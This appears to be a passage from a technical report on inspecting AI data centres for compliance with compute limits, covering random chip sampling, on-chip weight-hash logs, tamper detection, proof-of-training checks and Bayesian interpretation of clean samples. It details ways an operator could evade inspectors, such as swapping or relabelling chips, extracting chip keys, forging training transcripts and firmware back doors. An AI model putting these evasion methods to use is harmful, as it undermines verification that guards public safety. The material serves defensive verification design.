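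Seals are much less useful between visits. With 48 repairs a day spread over 1,400 racks, staff would open the average rack about once a month. Legitimate repairs would therefore break most seals before an inspector returned, unless inspectors lived on site and could replace them.

Cameras can cover the racks continuously, but they don't show what a technician does inside a rack. An operator who controls the recordings could also edit them, so the inspector should keep the only copy or use cameras that cryptographically sign their footage. Someone also has to watch the footage in time to act on it. In the Supermicro case, a recording of the relabelling would have been most useful to the Commerce officer on the morning of the visit.

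Guards at the exits can stop staff from carrying out a selected chip, but not from hiding it in a storeroom and fitting a spare in its place. The inspector should therefore count the spare chips before the draw and again after the examination.

The inspector could also shorten the wait by drawing five chips at a time instead of announcing all 105 at once. Each batch would be drawn from a new beacon value published just before that batch is examined, so each chip would be at risk for minutes instead of days. As with a single draw, the two sides would have to fix the number of batches and their times in advance. Batches disturb the operator's work for longer, because nobody can prepare the later trays until their chips are drawn.

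### Moving a label or an identity

A replacement helps the operator only if inspectors mistake it for the selected chip. Labels are weak evidence of identity because people can easily move or remake them. Besides the hair dryer in the Supermicro case, EconoTimes describes a Houston prosecution in which a warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings on goods with those of a brand that did not exist.

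A chip's identity is much harder to fake when it is read from the silicon. As in ping-based location checks, the inspector sends the chip a fresh random number and the chip signs it with its secret key. The inspector then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A copied sticker or a recording of an earlier reply would fail this test.

The operator could still cheat on this test by putting a decoy in the selected rack that passes the inspector's number over the network to the real chip, which might be in another building, and returns the real chip's answer. The inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the tray from the network and running the test with the inspectorate's own equipment. Disconnection does not help if the operator has extracted the real chip's secret key, because the decoy can then sign the number without contacting the real chip. Some older chips may have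 no such key, and the inspector would have to identify them by physical features instead.

The keys could also remove most of the advantage an operator gains from knowing which chips were selected. Shortly before the draw, the inspector could collect a signed hash of the entire log from every chip in the facility. At 64 bytes each, the hashes would take up about 6.5 megabytes and would reveal nothing useful about the operator's work. After the draw, each selected chip would have to produce a log that matched its hash. An operator who wanted to replace or clean chips would have to do so for all 14,300 before the hashes were collected, instead of only the three that were drawn.

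This would probably do more than any seal or camera, but it depends on logging firmware that no accelerator on sale appears to have. It also fails if the operator has already corrupted that firmware. Seals and cameras remain useful because they do not depend on the chip's own records being accurate.

If the draw selects position 49 of rack 572, the operator's staff could also swap that rack's number plate with another's and lead the inspector to the wrong rack. Inspectors can avoid this by making their own map of the halls when they check the list, then using fixed points such as doors and pillars to find each rack.

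### Moving hardware between sites

An operator with several sites can use the same chips to satisfy inspectors more than once. If some of the chips listed at one site are really in a secret data center, the operator can fill the gaps with chips from another site, then send them back before inspectors visit that site. If inspectors are about to visit a building, the operator could also remove any chips there that were used in a forbidden run.

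Moving all the hardware used for a run is slow. The 199 racks in the example weigh more than a tonne each, so they would fill at least ten 20-tonne trucks, and staff would first have to disconnect the power and cooling. With a day's notice, this would be difficult to finish or to hide from a camera at the loading dock. Individual trays are much easier to move, which is another reason to have inspectors at the exits before the draw.

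Simultaneous visits prevent borrowing, because a chip can't be in two places at once, but they need more people. Examining an operator's four facilities at once, with five inspectors at each, would take 20 people. Alternatively, two people at every site could stop chips from being moved and seal the selected racks, while one team of five travelled from site to site to examine them. That would take 13 people, but the chips at the last site would have to stay under seal for several days.

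Comparing the chips sampled at different sites is a poor way to detect whether an operator has moved chips between them. If an inspector recorded 20 chips at one facility and the operator then moved all 100,800 to another, a second sample of 20 would have only a 0.4% chance of including a chip from the first. A better check would require every listed chip at every site to answer a signed challenge within the same few minutes, with trusted servers nearby to check roughly where each reply came from. This would reveal borrowed chips without a visit, although an operator could claim that chips that didn't answer were under maintenance.

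None of these measures prevents borrowing chips from a site or company outside the inspection system. The inspector can still catch this if each chip is identified by a key built into its silicon, because a borrowed chip's key would not match the entry on the list.

### Claiming that a chip is broken or gone

Chips sometimes fail, so inspectors can't treat every missing or dead chip as a violation. But genuine failures should rarely affect a small random sample. Suppose one in twenty of the facility's chips fails each year and each stays out of service for a month. About 420 chips, or 0.4%, would then be out of service at any time. A random sample of 20 would include at least one of them 8% of the time and at least two only 0.3% of the time. It would include three or more in about one in 13,000 inspections.

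An operator hiding the 14,300-chip run would typically need to explain away about three chips. An excuse might work for one chip, but excuses for about three would be very suspicious.

The operator should have to keep failed chips for inspection and list them before the sample is drawn. To hide all 14,300 of the run's chips on that list, the operator would have to report a failure rate more than 30 times the expected one. Hiding a small part of the run among real failures would be easier, so the inspector should also examine a few of the listed chips.

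If the operator reports a failure only after the draw, the inspector should treat it like a refusal and add 12 random chips to the sample. The inspector should still take the broken chip, because its serial number may be readable and its log may survive even if its processor does not. The hardest case is a chip damaged so badly that neither the serial number nor the log can be recovered, but the inspector may still be able to tell from the damage whether the failure was an accident.

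If the operator says a chip has left the building, the inspector should ask for the shipping record and trace the chip to its new holder. An operator who can't say where the chip went has broken the chain of custody, whatever the chip was used for. The added random chips are useful here too, because tracing one shipment could take weeks and an operator might want the delay.

### Drawing a second sample

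An inspector who suspects that staff have interfered with the selected chips can draw a new sample and examine it immediately. Suppose the operator had time to replace 90% of the incriminating chips in a sample of 20, leaving a 25% chance of detection. Examining five more chips before anyone could touch them would, on its own, have a 53% chance of exposing the run, and would raise the overall chance of detection to 65%.

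The inspection rule should include the possibility of a second draw from the start, perhaps with a one-in-three chance on any visit, decided by a beacon value. Honest operators would then not see a second draw as an accusation, and dishonest ones could never be sure that the first sample was the last. Results from the first sample must still count, or the second draw would give an operator who failed the first another chance to pass.

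A second draw helps only if the first one failed because the operator had time to act. If the operator has extracted the chips' keys and prepared convincing decoys for the whole run before the visit, the new sample will contain decoys too.

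## Examining a chip and matching its log to a training run

After a signed challenge confirms that a selected chip is the one on the list, the inspector checks it for tampering and reads its log. The operator has to show what computation produced each hash. The chance that these checks expose a chip from a forbidden run is q. Most of the sample sizes so far are based on a q of 100%.

### How a chip makes its log

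In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware runs underneath the operator's programs and makes the log. At every tick of the chip's clock, the firmware has a tiny probability of pausing the chip's work. When it does, it copies the part of memory that contains model weights, sends the copy to the server's ordinary processor for the operator to store, and computes a hash of the copy. The chip then resumes training.

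The operator keeps the copy but must not be able to alter the hash. The firmware can store the hash on the chip, in permanent memory that nothing else can write to. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash with its secret key and send it to a server the inspector trusts, then stay paused until the server confirms receipt. Storing hashes on the chip suits facilities with no outside connection. At 0.1 snapshots a day and 64 bytes a hash, five years of hashes take up only 12 kilobytes.

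The copies are much larger. If a model with a trillion weights fills a 72-chip rack, each chip holds about 28 gigabytes of it, so the snapshots from a 90-day run on 14,300 chips would take up about 3.6 petabytes. An honest operator has to keep them all so it can account for the hashes.

The snapshots must come at random times, because an operator who knew when the next one was due could load harmless weights just beforehand and put the real ones back afterwards. Shavit considered having a trusted server order the snapshots, which would allow fewer of them, but the operator could delay the order long enough to swap the weights.

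### What signed firmware guarantees

A chip with signed firmware will not start unless the firmware carries the chipmaker's signature. If the chipmaker signs only versions that keep a log, every working chip will keep one. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs.

Older firmware versions without logging may also carry valid signatures, so the chip has to refuse to revert to them. An operator could also train on the old firmware and install the new version just before an inspection. To prevent this, Shavit proposes that chips report remotely, well before any inspection, that they have updated. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter on the chip that can only go up and does so whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. An inspector who found the counter above zero would know that the log had gaps.

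These protections are weaker when the operator owns the chip and can spend months attacking it in a laboratory. Baker and colleagues describe the record of such hardware as mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Security has improved elsewhere. Publicly known methods of breaking into an iPhone, for example, now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. But several of the experts Baker and colleagues interviewed recommended a separate region of the chip dedicated to security, which leading AI chips lack.

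### What a tamper check can see

An inspector would start with the packaging, looking for broken seals, drill marks and fresh solder. Finding changes to the silicon itself takes special equipment. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a cheap method that leaves the chip intact and on its circuit board. Silicon becomes transparent to light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, just beyond what people can see. Ordinary digital cameras can detect this light without the filter that normally blocks it. Huang shone infrared LEDs through the back of several chips and photographed the reflections from the metal layer closest to the transistors.

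The images show memory blocks, input and output circuits, and areas of dense logic. At best, each pixel covers about 1.1 thousandths of a millimetre, so individual logic gates are too small to see. Huang compares several other methods.

| Method | What it shows | Main limitation | Destroys the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary X-rays | Size of the silicon, position of connecting wires | Shows little of the circuits | No |
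| Infrared camera | Large and medium-sized blocks of circuitry | Cannot show single logic gates | No |
| X-ray ptychography | Pattern of transistors | Needs an X-ray source the size of a building | No |
| Electron microscope | Individual transistors | Someone must first strip off the layers above them | Yes |

None of these methods would reveal a change in doping, the impurities in the silicon that determine how a transistor behaves. Huang proposes combining the camera with a self-test built into the chip. If the test is complicated enough, faking the right answers takes enough extra circuitry for the camera to detect.

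The infrared method also requires the silicon on the back of the chip to be exposed, so an inspector would have to remove the accelerator's heat sink or cold plate. The inspector would also need a picture of what the chip should look like. Huang demonstrated the method on chips much older and simpler than a modern accelerator, including a touchscreen controller from early iPhones.

Some attacks leave no visible marks on a chip for inspectors to photograph. An operator might extract the chip's secret key by measuring its power use or radio emissions while it runs, without cutting into it. The operator could then use the key to forge a log that would pass every signature check.

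### On site or at a neutral site

Where the chips are examined affects which of these checks are practical. Shavit thinks it makes sense to send an inspector to the data center when several of the selected chips are there. The inspector can use portable equipment to read serial numbers and logs, and probably to take infrared pictures. A neutral laboratory could have electron microscopes, and examining the chips there would keep foreign inspectors out of the data center.

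Shipping creates a new opportunity to cheat, which Huang calls an "evil courier" attack. Someone from each side would have to travel with the crate, and the chip should prove its identity again on arrival.

An inspector could examine all 20 chips on site and send three of them to a laboratory. But if the operator had altered only the 14,300 chips used in the run, the chance that at least one of those three was altered would be just 37%. If the inspector suspects physical tampering that only a laboratory can find, most of the sample needs to go there.

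### When the chipmaker sides with the operator

All these checks look for changes made after the chip left the factory, but a government with its own chipmaker could have the cheat built in. The chipmaker might sign firmware with a hidden way to turn off logging, keep a copy of every chip's secret key, or add a circuit that bypasses the log. The chips would show no damage and would all match one another.

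Publishing the design of the part that checks the firmware would let outsiders look for such back doors. Google's OpenTitan project has produced an open design, and Shavit reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to adopt another, called Caliptra. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to transfer the power to approve firmware from the maker to the inspector.

The inspector would still have to confirm that the finished chips match the published design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and stripping and scanning them one at a time would be slow. Baker and colleagues propose stripping many copies of the same chip, each down to a different layer, and scanning them all at once. This should reveal a circuit that the maker put in every copy, but not an alteration to a single chip, because the inspector scans only one layer of each copy.

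If the security features of existing chips could not be fixed, owners would have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

### From a hash to a training run

Suppose the log is genuine and contains nine hashes from the past 90 days. For each hash, the operator must produce the stored snapshot, and the inspector checks that it gives the same hash, which in practice no other data will. The operator must then explain where the snapshot came from by supplying the transcript of the training run, including its checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved during the run).

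Rerunning the whole transcript would take as much computation as the original run. Hengrui Jia and colleagues had already proposed a cheaper check in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), for developers who want to prove that they trained a model themselves. The developer saves a checkpoint every k training steps. The checker chooses a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, Wᵢ and Wᵢ₊ₖ, reruns only the k steps between them, and gets a new set of weights, W′ᵢ₊ₖ. The segment passes if

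‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The left-hand side is the distance between the saved weights and the recalculated ones, and ε is a small allowance for slight differences between runs of the same training. For a chip inspection, the rerun would start at the last checkpoint before the snapshot and end at the moment of the snapshot. The inspector would then compare the chip's piece of the model with the same piece of the result. The rerun only has to come close to the stored snapshot, which must itself match the hash exactly.

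ε must be small enough to reject false transcripts but large enough for honest operators to pass. *SciCheck* (2026) divides the error by the distance the weights moved during the segment. The checker first reruns segments known to be honest and sets ε a margin above the largest error they produce. It draws the segments to be checked at random, and only after the developer has committed to the transcript, for the same reason that a chip inspection fixes the list of chips before the draw.

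Saving more checkpoints makes each segment of the run faster to rerun but takes more storage. If an operator divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 1,000 segments, rerunning one takes 10^23 FLOP, or 18 days on a single rack of the example chips. With 10,000 segments, it takes less than two days, so checking one snapshot from each of 20 chips would take about five weeks. But for a model with a trillion weights, 10,000 checkpoints fill at least 20 petabytes, and several times as much with the extra data needed to resume training.

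### How an operator could fake a transcript

Jia and colleagues defined a dishonest forgery as one that takes less computation than real training. Within about a year, other researchers had published forgeries that passed their check. One family of attacks joins pieces of different training runs. Each piece is real and passes when rerun, so the only false segment is the join. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and one is a false join, rerunning 20 segments at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Random sampling works well for detecting a run that used thousands of chips, but very poorly for finding a single false segment.

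In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud therefore looked for tests that need little enough compute to apply to every segment. One test relies on a model briefly doing better on examples it has just seen. If a checkpoint does not show this effect on the data that the transcript lists just before it, the transcript is probably false. They also look for sudden jumps in the weights and require the starting weights and the order of the data to be verifiably random. Together these tests caught all the attacks published by then. However, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that this kind of statistical test can't reliably detect extra data that the developer left out of the transcript.

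Shavit calls the inspector's problem Proof-of-Training-Transcript. It is harder than the problem Jia and colleagues addressed, because a data-center operator has the true transcript and can alter it, whereas their forger had only the finished model and the data. The operator may also be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the original run. At the example facility, the 86,500 chips outside the forbidden run could do six times as much computation as the run, though they would record snapshots of the forgery as they worked. Shavit's standard is that a good scheme almost always accepts a true transcript, takes few resources to apply, and ensures that any forgery likely to pass would take too many resources to be practical. He offers no scheme that provably meets this standard, and none of the later work described here offers one for a frontier-scale run.

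An operator might disguise one run of 2×10^26 FLOP as four permitted runs of 5×10^25, each starting with the weights the previous one produced. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights generated by a known formula from a short seed. Developers often have good reason to build on an existing model, so a workable rule would have to allow that and count the computation already spent on the existing model.

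An operator could also submit code that only pretends to train. Baker and colleagues give the example of a program that reads finished weights hidden in the "training data" and copies them into the model. They would require each step to have the form

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here each g is a gradient, which measures how small changes in the weights affect the model's error, and u is a short, simple rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights. The inspector can calculate the gradients independently, which makes it hard to substitute a program that copies weights from elsewhere.

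### Committing to the data in advance

The most promising defence in Shavit's paper is to have the operator commit to the settings and data before training starts. The firmware records a hash of both in the chip's log before any snapshot of the run, so the operator can't wait for a snapshot before committing. To forge a transcript, the operator would need to choose data that would produce, at an unpredictable moment, weights that nobody had yet calculated.

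The operator also has to settle on a transcript without knowing all the tests it will face, which makes forgery riskier. Inspectors can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods, and can apply tests developed later to old transcripts.

### Repeating a calculation exactly

Forgery would also be harder if honest training could be repeated exactly, since the inspector could then set ε to zero. But computers round numbers after every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-term calculation that comes to 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. Such differences build up over a long run.

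Badash and colleagues worked out the order of operations and the rounding that three generations of Nvidia chips use to multiply matrices, which is most of the work in training. They could then reproduce the chips' results bit for bit on an ordinary processor in every test, including multiplications of matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The operator's software doesn't have to change or slow down. But ordinary processors are far slower than accelerators, and the method covers only matrix multiplication, so it is better suited to checking single operations than whole segments.

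Another approach is to make the training repeatable. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s over about a month, fixing the order of every sum and every piece of data. Anyone can rerun any of its roughly 81,000 steps on a single machine, even one with a laptop processor from a different maker, and get exactly the published result, so a rerun would clearly reveal an altered step.

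Training ran about five times slower than with well-optimised conventional software, and nearly seven times slower when the developers hashed the full state at every step. With a fivefold slowdown, a permitted run that would normally use 14,300 chips for 90 days would need 71,500 chips to finish in the same time. Shavit thought operators would accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the hashing overhead, but the model took only about 4×10^21 FLOP to train, 25,000 times less than the limit in the example. *OVIG* (2026) also says exact repetition is difficult to deploy in speed-optimised training.

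Liu and Sharma's check is weaker but takes much less computation. Their software records a short fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random 1% of updates. To hide a false update from the fingerprint, a developer has to change many weights, which makes the update easier to catch in a replay. If a developer inserted 300 false updates, the software would have a 95% chance of replaying at least one. Training took at most 19% longer in tests on models with up to two billion weights, and the software caught nearly every change to the data that was large enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model.

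Their system was built for scientists checking one another's results. The checking program runs on the developer's own computers, and it is secure only if the developer cannot copy or alter it. An inspector could not assume that a government would be unable to do so. The method also proves only that a declared run happened as described. The inspector would still need the snapshot on the chip to show that the chip worked on that run.

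### Keeping the weights and data secret

Rerunning a segment requires the real weights, data and code, which may be among the operator's most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes doing this on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The operator first gives the inspector only hashes of the transcript. The inspector uses them to choose segments, and the operator loads the actual data into the cluster. The cluster checks that the data match the hashes, reruns the segments and reports only whether they passed.

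Both sides have to trust this cluster. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector supply and guard the machines while the operator controls the room around them. The operator could then search people as they left and block radio signals, and the inspector could be confident that nobody had altered the hardware. The cluster could also add up the computation in the transcript or test what the finished model can do. Different types of chip round numbers differently, so each type might need its own cluster.

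Confidential computing, a set of security features already in some accelerators, can do this without a separate building. It encrypts data while the chip works on it and proves which program is running. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that current versions give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are typically unsuitable for training the largest models.

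Cryptographers are working on replacing trusted hardware with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first such proof for training a neural network. According to Liu and Sharma, the proof takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with a trillion weights would take about a day per update, or more than 200 years for a run of 80,000 updates.

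Later work has reduced the problem. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hides the data and gradients but covers only fine-tuning that adjusts a small add-on to a fixed model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a proof that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation this proof requires does not grow with the number of training steps, but the proof would not show how much computation the training took. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that such proofs also reveal the training method, which is often a trade secret, because the checker needs it to verify the proof.

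### Finding the weights in memory

A chip's memory contains gradients and working data as well as weights, and every training program arranges them differently, so firmware that hashes the wrong region will miss the weights. Shavit suggests that the firmware could also save a copy of the program running on the chip, so that inspectors could later work out where the weights had been. A stricter rule would let the chip run only programs that a trusted server had checked and signed, much as Apple controls which programs run on its phones. This would be a serious burden for developers who change their code many times a day. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could also disguise the weights as some other kind of data, which they list as an unsolved problem.

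### Telling training from other work

An operator with a suspicious hash may say that the chip was simulating the climate or answering customers' questions. For simulations, Baker and colleagues propose the same check as for training. The operator periodically saves the simulation's state, and the inspector reruns the calculation between two saved states. The operator would then need records of all the work on its chips. Shavit already requires transcripts of small training runs as well as large ones, because a snapshot alone does not show how large its run was.

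Serving a finished model should be easier to recognise. The weights don't change, so if the firmware finds the right region of memory, a chip that serves one model for 90 days will record the same hash nine times, while a chip in a training run will almost certainly record nine different ones. Comparing the hashes needs no rerun and reveals nothing about the model, though an operator who often switched models would have to explain the changes.

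### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training data include the model's own attempts, so the operator can't commit to them in advance. The operator also can't randomize the data order, one of the main defences against forgery, when each batch depends on the last. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitment to this kind of training.

Work on reproducing a model's outputs exactly may help inspectors match a chip's log to a training run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that an inspector can reproduce a model's output bit for bit on Nvidia hardware without slowing the original work. The operator has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together at each step. The software must also avoid a class of operations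 that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Checking a statistically useful sample would take tens to hundreds of ordinary processors.

An operator could therefore commit to the tasks, the grading program and the random seeds before training. These and the starting weights would determine the model's attempts at the tasks, so an inspector could regenerate some attempts to check them. This would be much harder if the tasks involved websites or other software outside the operator's control, or if the chips generated attempts with slightly outdated weights, as they often do. No one appears to have published a test of such a scheme at the scale of a frontier run.

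### What value of q is defensible

Accelerators on sale in December 2026 don't keep the log, so q is zero for them. Scher and Thiergart rated weight logging as moderately feasible and one to five years away. The AViD report still lists evidence about training as a direction for future research.

If chips did keep the log, most ways an examination could fail would be independent of each other. Over 90 days, almost every chip in the run would record at least one snapshot, but some logs would be unreadable and some reruns would be inconclusive. A q of 80% seems reasonable against a company that had not prepared a forgery, since it would have no permitted run to match the snapshot. A q of 50% is more cautious against a well-prepared government, and it raises the sample for the 14,300-chip run only from 25 chips to 41.

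The larger risk is a method that works on every chip at once, such as a stolen signing key, a firmware back door or a reliable way to forge transcripts. In the earlier formula, e is the probability that the operator has such a method. Nobody has measured e, so the values in the table are illustrations.

| Situation | q | e | Chips examined | Chance of detecting the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators on sale today | 0% | – | Any number | 0% |
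| Logging chips, unprepared company | 80% | 10% | 25 | 86% |
| Logging chips, well-prepared government | 50% | 30% | 41 | 67% |
| The same, with the chipmaker's help | 50% | 50% | 41 | 48% |

An inspectorate could reasonably plan its samples around a q of 50%, but it could not responsibly promise any overall chance of detection until a working logging chip and a complete transcript check existed and skilled outsiders had been free to attack both for a long time.

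## Interpreting a clean sample and a suspicious chip

Suppose the inspector examines 20 chips at the example facility and finds nothing wrong. If the operator had done a run on 14,300 chips, the sample would have had a 95% chance of exposing it. The chance that the operator complied also depends on how likely cheating was before the inspection, so it is not necessarily 95%.

### Updating on a clean sample

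If 100 of 1,000 facilities like this one hid such a run, inspectors who sampled 20 chips at each facility would catch 95 of the 100 and miss five. If there were no false alarms, all 900 honest facilities would have clean samples too. Five of the 905 clean samples, or 0.6%, would then come from cheating facilities, so a clean sample lowers the chance of cheating from 10% to 0.6%.

If π is the chance of cheating before the inspection and p is the detection probability, the chance afterwards is

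π(1 − p) / (1 − πp)

Researchers who check whether a country is free of a disease use the same calculation. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* expresses the result as the "probability of freedom from infection", which is one minus the probability of infection. The starting probability is partly a matter of judgment. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, a study of whether a tapeworm was present in Sweden, Finland and Norway, started from a 50% chance of infection although none of the three countries had ever recorded a case. A chip inspectorate could also start every operator at 50%, which would avoid ranking countries by honesty. A clean sample would then leave a 4.8% chance of cheating.

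The result applies only to runs at least as large as the one the inspector planned for. Sampling the same 20 chips would have had only a 44% chance of exposing a run on 2,900 chips, so a clean sample lowers the chance of such a run from 10% to about 6%. The next table gives the run size above which each clean sample would have had more than a 95% chance of exposing the run. It assumes 90 days of training, 40% utilisation and examinations that always work.

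| Chips examined, all clean | Largest footprint left open | Size of that run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14,000 chips | 10^26 FLOP |
| 100 | 3,000 chips | 2×10^25 FLOP |
| 300 | 1,000 chips | 7×10^24 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 300 chips | 2×10^24 FLOP |

### One flaw that blinds every examination

These figures assume that examinations fail independently. If there is a 20% chance that a cheating operator has broken the firmware lock and can clean every log at once, the earlier formula for such common failures gives a 24% chance of missing the run, instead of 5%. A clean sample then lowers the chance of cheating from 10% to only 2.6%.

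| Chance of cheating before | After a clean sample, no common flaw | After a clean sample, 20% chance of a common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 31% | 68% |

Examining all 100,800 chips would lower the 2.6% only to 2.2%. Halving the chance of a flaw, for example by paying outsiders to attack the firmware, would lower it to 1.6% with the original 20 chips. The inspector should estimate the chance that a cheating operator has found a flaw, which may be well above the chance for operators in general, because finding a flaw makes an operator more likely to cheat.

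Repeated visits don't solve this problem either, because a lock that is broken on one visit will still be broken on the next. After four clean visits, the chance of cheating would still be about 2.2%, nearly 60 times higher than the 0.04% it would be if each visit had an independent 24% chance of missing the run.

Even without a common flaw, confidence eventually stops growing because an honest operator may start to cheat. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* describes the same limit for polio in Australia, where travellers may bring the virus back. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* put that risk at around one in 1,000 a month for Nigeria. If a chip operator had a 2% chance of starting a forbidden run each quarter, the chance that it was cheating would settle at about 0.1% just after each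 clean visit and 2.1% just before the next, no matter how many earlier visits were clean.

### False alarms

Compliant chips will sometimes look suspicious. If each has a 1% chance of looking suspicious, a sample of 20 has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, and a sample of 210 has an 88% chance.

Lost records alone could produce an error rate of 1%. If each chip has about nine snapshots over 90 days and storage faults destroy one snapshot in 1,000, about 0.9% of chips would have a hash that the operator can't account for. Keeping a second copy in another building should make such losses very rare. Random hardware errors matter less. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found between about one and 30 memory errors per billion hours of device operation. At the higher rate, about one device in 15,000 would have an error in 90 days.

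The error rate that an inspection regime can bear depends on how many chips it examines over its lifetime. Let h be the chance that an honest chip leads to a wrongful accusation, s the number of chips per visit, v the number of visits, and A the chance of any wrongful accusation that the two sides will accept. Then

h ≤ 1 − (1 − A)^(1/(sv))

which is roughly A/(sv) when A is small. The table sets A at 10%. The last column assumes that the inspector follows up every alarm and that the follow-up clears 99% of the honest chips.

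| Inspections | Examinations | Highest error rate if every alarm is an accusation | Highest error rate with follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chips a quarter for one year | 80 | 1 in 760 | 1 in 8 |
| 20 chips a quarter for ten years | 800 | 1 in 7,600 | 1 in 76 |
| 105 chips a quarter for ten years | 4,200 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 400 |

With good follow-up, a 1% error rate is therefore tolerable for samples of 20 chips but not for the cautious samples of 105. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would require an estimated 401,000 examinations a year worldwide. At a 1% error rate, these would produce about 4,000 false alarms a year, or 11 a day, and inspectors would use most of their skill to clear honest operators.

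### One suspicious chip or several

A single suspicious chip is weak evidence of a large run. A sample of 20 chips should include about three from a run that uses 14,300 chips, so finding only one is slightly more likely with an honest operator who has a 1% error rate than with a cheating one.

| Suspicious chips out of 20 | Chance if the operator is honest | Chance if there was a 14,300-chip run | Chance of cheating, starting from 10% |
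|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 17% | 14% | 8% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 23% | 62% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 24% | 97% |

One suspicious chip is more worrying if the run might be smaller. For a run on 2,900 chips, finding one raises the chance of cheating from 10% to about 20%. The table also assumes that honest errors are independent. A bad firmware update or a failed storage server could make three chips look suspicious at once even if no one is cheating, so the inspector should check what the chips have in common before drawing conclusions.

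Training runs tend to fill whole racks, so examining several chips from one rack is a poor way to find a run but a good way to confirm one. Suppose the inspector examines five more chips from the suspicious chip's rack and treats two or more suspicious ones as confirmation. This test would wrongly flag an honest rack only 0.1% of the time. It would flag a rack used in the run 81% of the time, even if half of all examinations missed the evidence. An operator could weaken the test by spreading the run thinly over many racks, so the inspector should also draw 20 new chips from the whole facility.

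### A response agreed in advance

If the two sides settle the follow-up steps before the first inspection, neither can invent rules to suit the result. A schedule for the example facility might look like this:

1. Within three days, the inspector reads the chip's log again with different equipment and repeats the rerun that failed. The rack stays sealed.
2. Within a week, the inspector examines five neighbouring chips and a new random sample of 20.
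3. Within two weeks, the operator supplies transcripts for everything the rack did in the period, and the inspector reruns more segments.
4. Within a month, a standing commission of experts from both sides hears the operator's explanation. Inspectors meanwhile sample more heavily and interview staff.
5. If the question is still open, the operator switches off the suspect chips until the commission reaches a finding.

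The deadlines matter because the run may still be going on. If inspectors find the first evidence on day 30 of a 90-day run, an investigation without deadlines could easily outlast the training.

Baker and colleagues describe a similar escalation, from requests for clarification to precautionary pauses. They point out that the burden of a focused investigation also gives operators a reason to keep good records. The IAEA responds to some ambiguous findings by counting a plant's entire nuclear inventory again. In the later stages, inspectors may need to see more than a pass or fail result, and Baker and colleagues suggest starting with the operator's own employees, who may already have access to the records.

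The commission may also need evidence from outside the building, for instance if the operator blames a fault at another site. A government could then request a challenge inspection, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. The precedent is the special inspection that the IAEA demanded in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, so an agreement also has to specify what follows a refusal. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as more intensive inspections or the loss of access to the other side's market.

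### Malice or malfunction

Even a careful investigation may end with a mismatch that nobody can explain. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or a mistake in the inspector's software could cause a hash mismatch, and the mismatch looks the same in each case. If inspectors readily accept malfunction as an excuse, the threat of detection no longer deters cheating, but if they treat every fault as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

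A patient operator could exploit this by keeping a run small enough to blend in with honest errors. If 1% of honest chips look suspicious and the operator trains on another 1%, about 1,000 chips, the share of chips that look suspicious rises only to 2%. Inspectors would have to examine about 1,500 chips to reliably tell 2% from 1%, which would take nearly four years at 105 chips per quarter. By then the operator could have finished a run of 10^26 FLOP. The operator could also keep poor records from the start, so that inspectors come to regard a high error rate as normal.

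Cankaya proposes extensive testing beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, followed by an agreed procedure that always ends in a finding of either error or malice. He doesn't specify the procedure and asks readers with treaty experience for suggestions. In his system, which monitors network traffic instead of relying on logs in the chips, an operator fails outright if it can't produce a record or if the record doesn't match its hash. A rerun that gives a different result only triggers an investigation.

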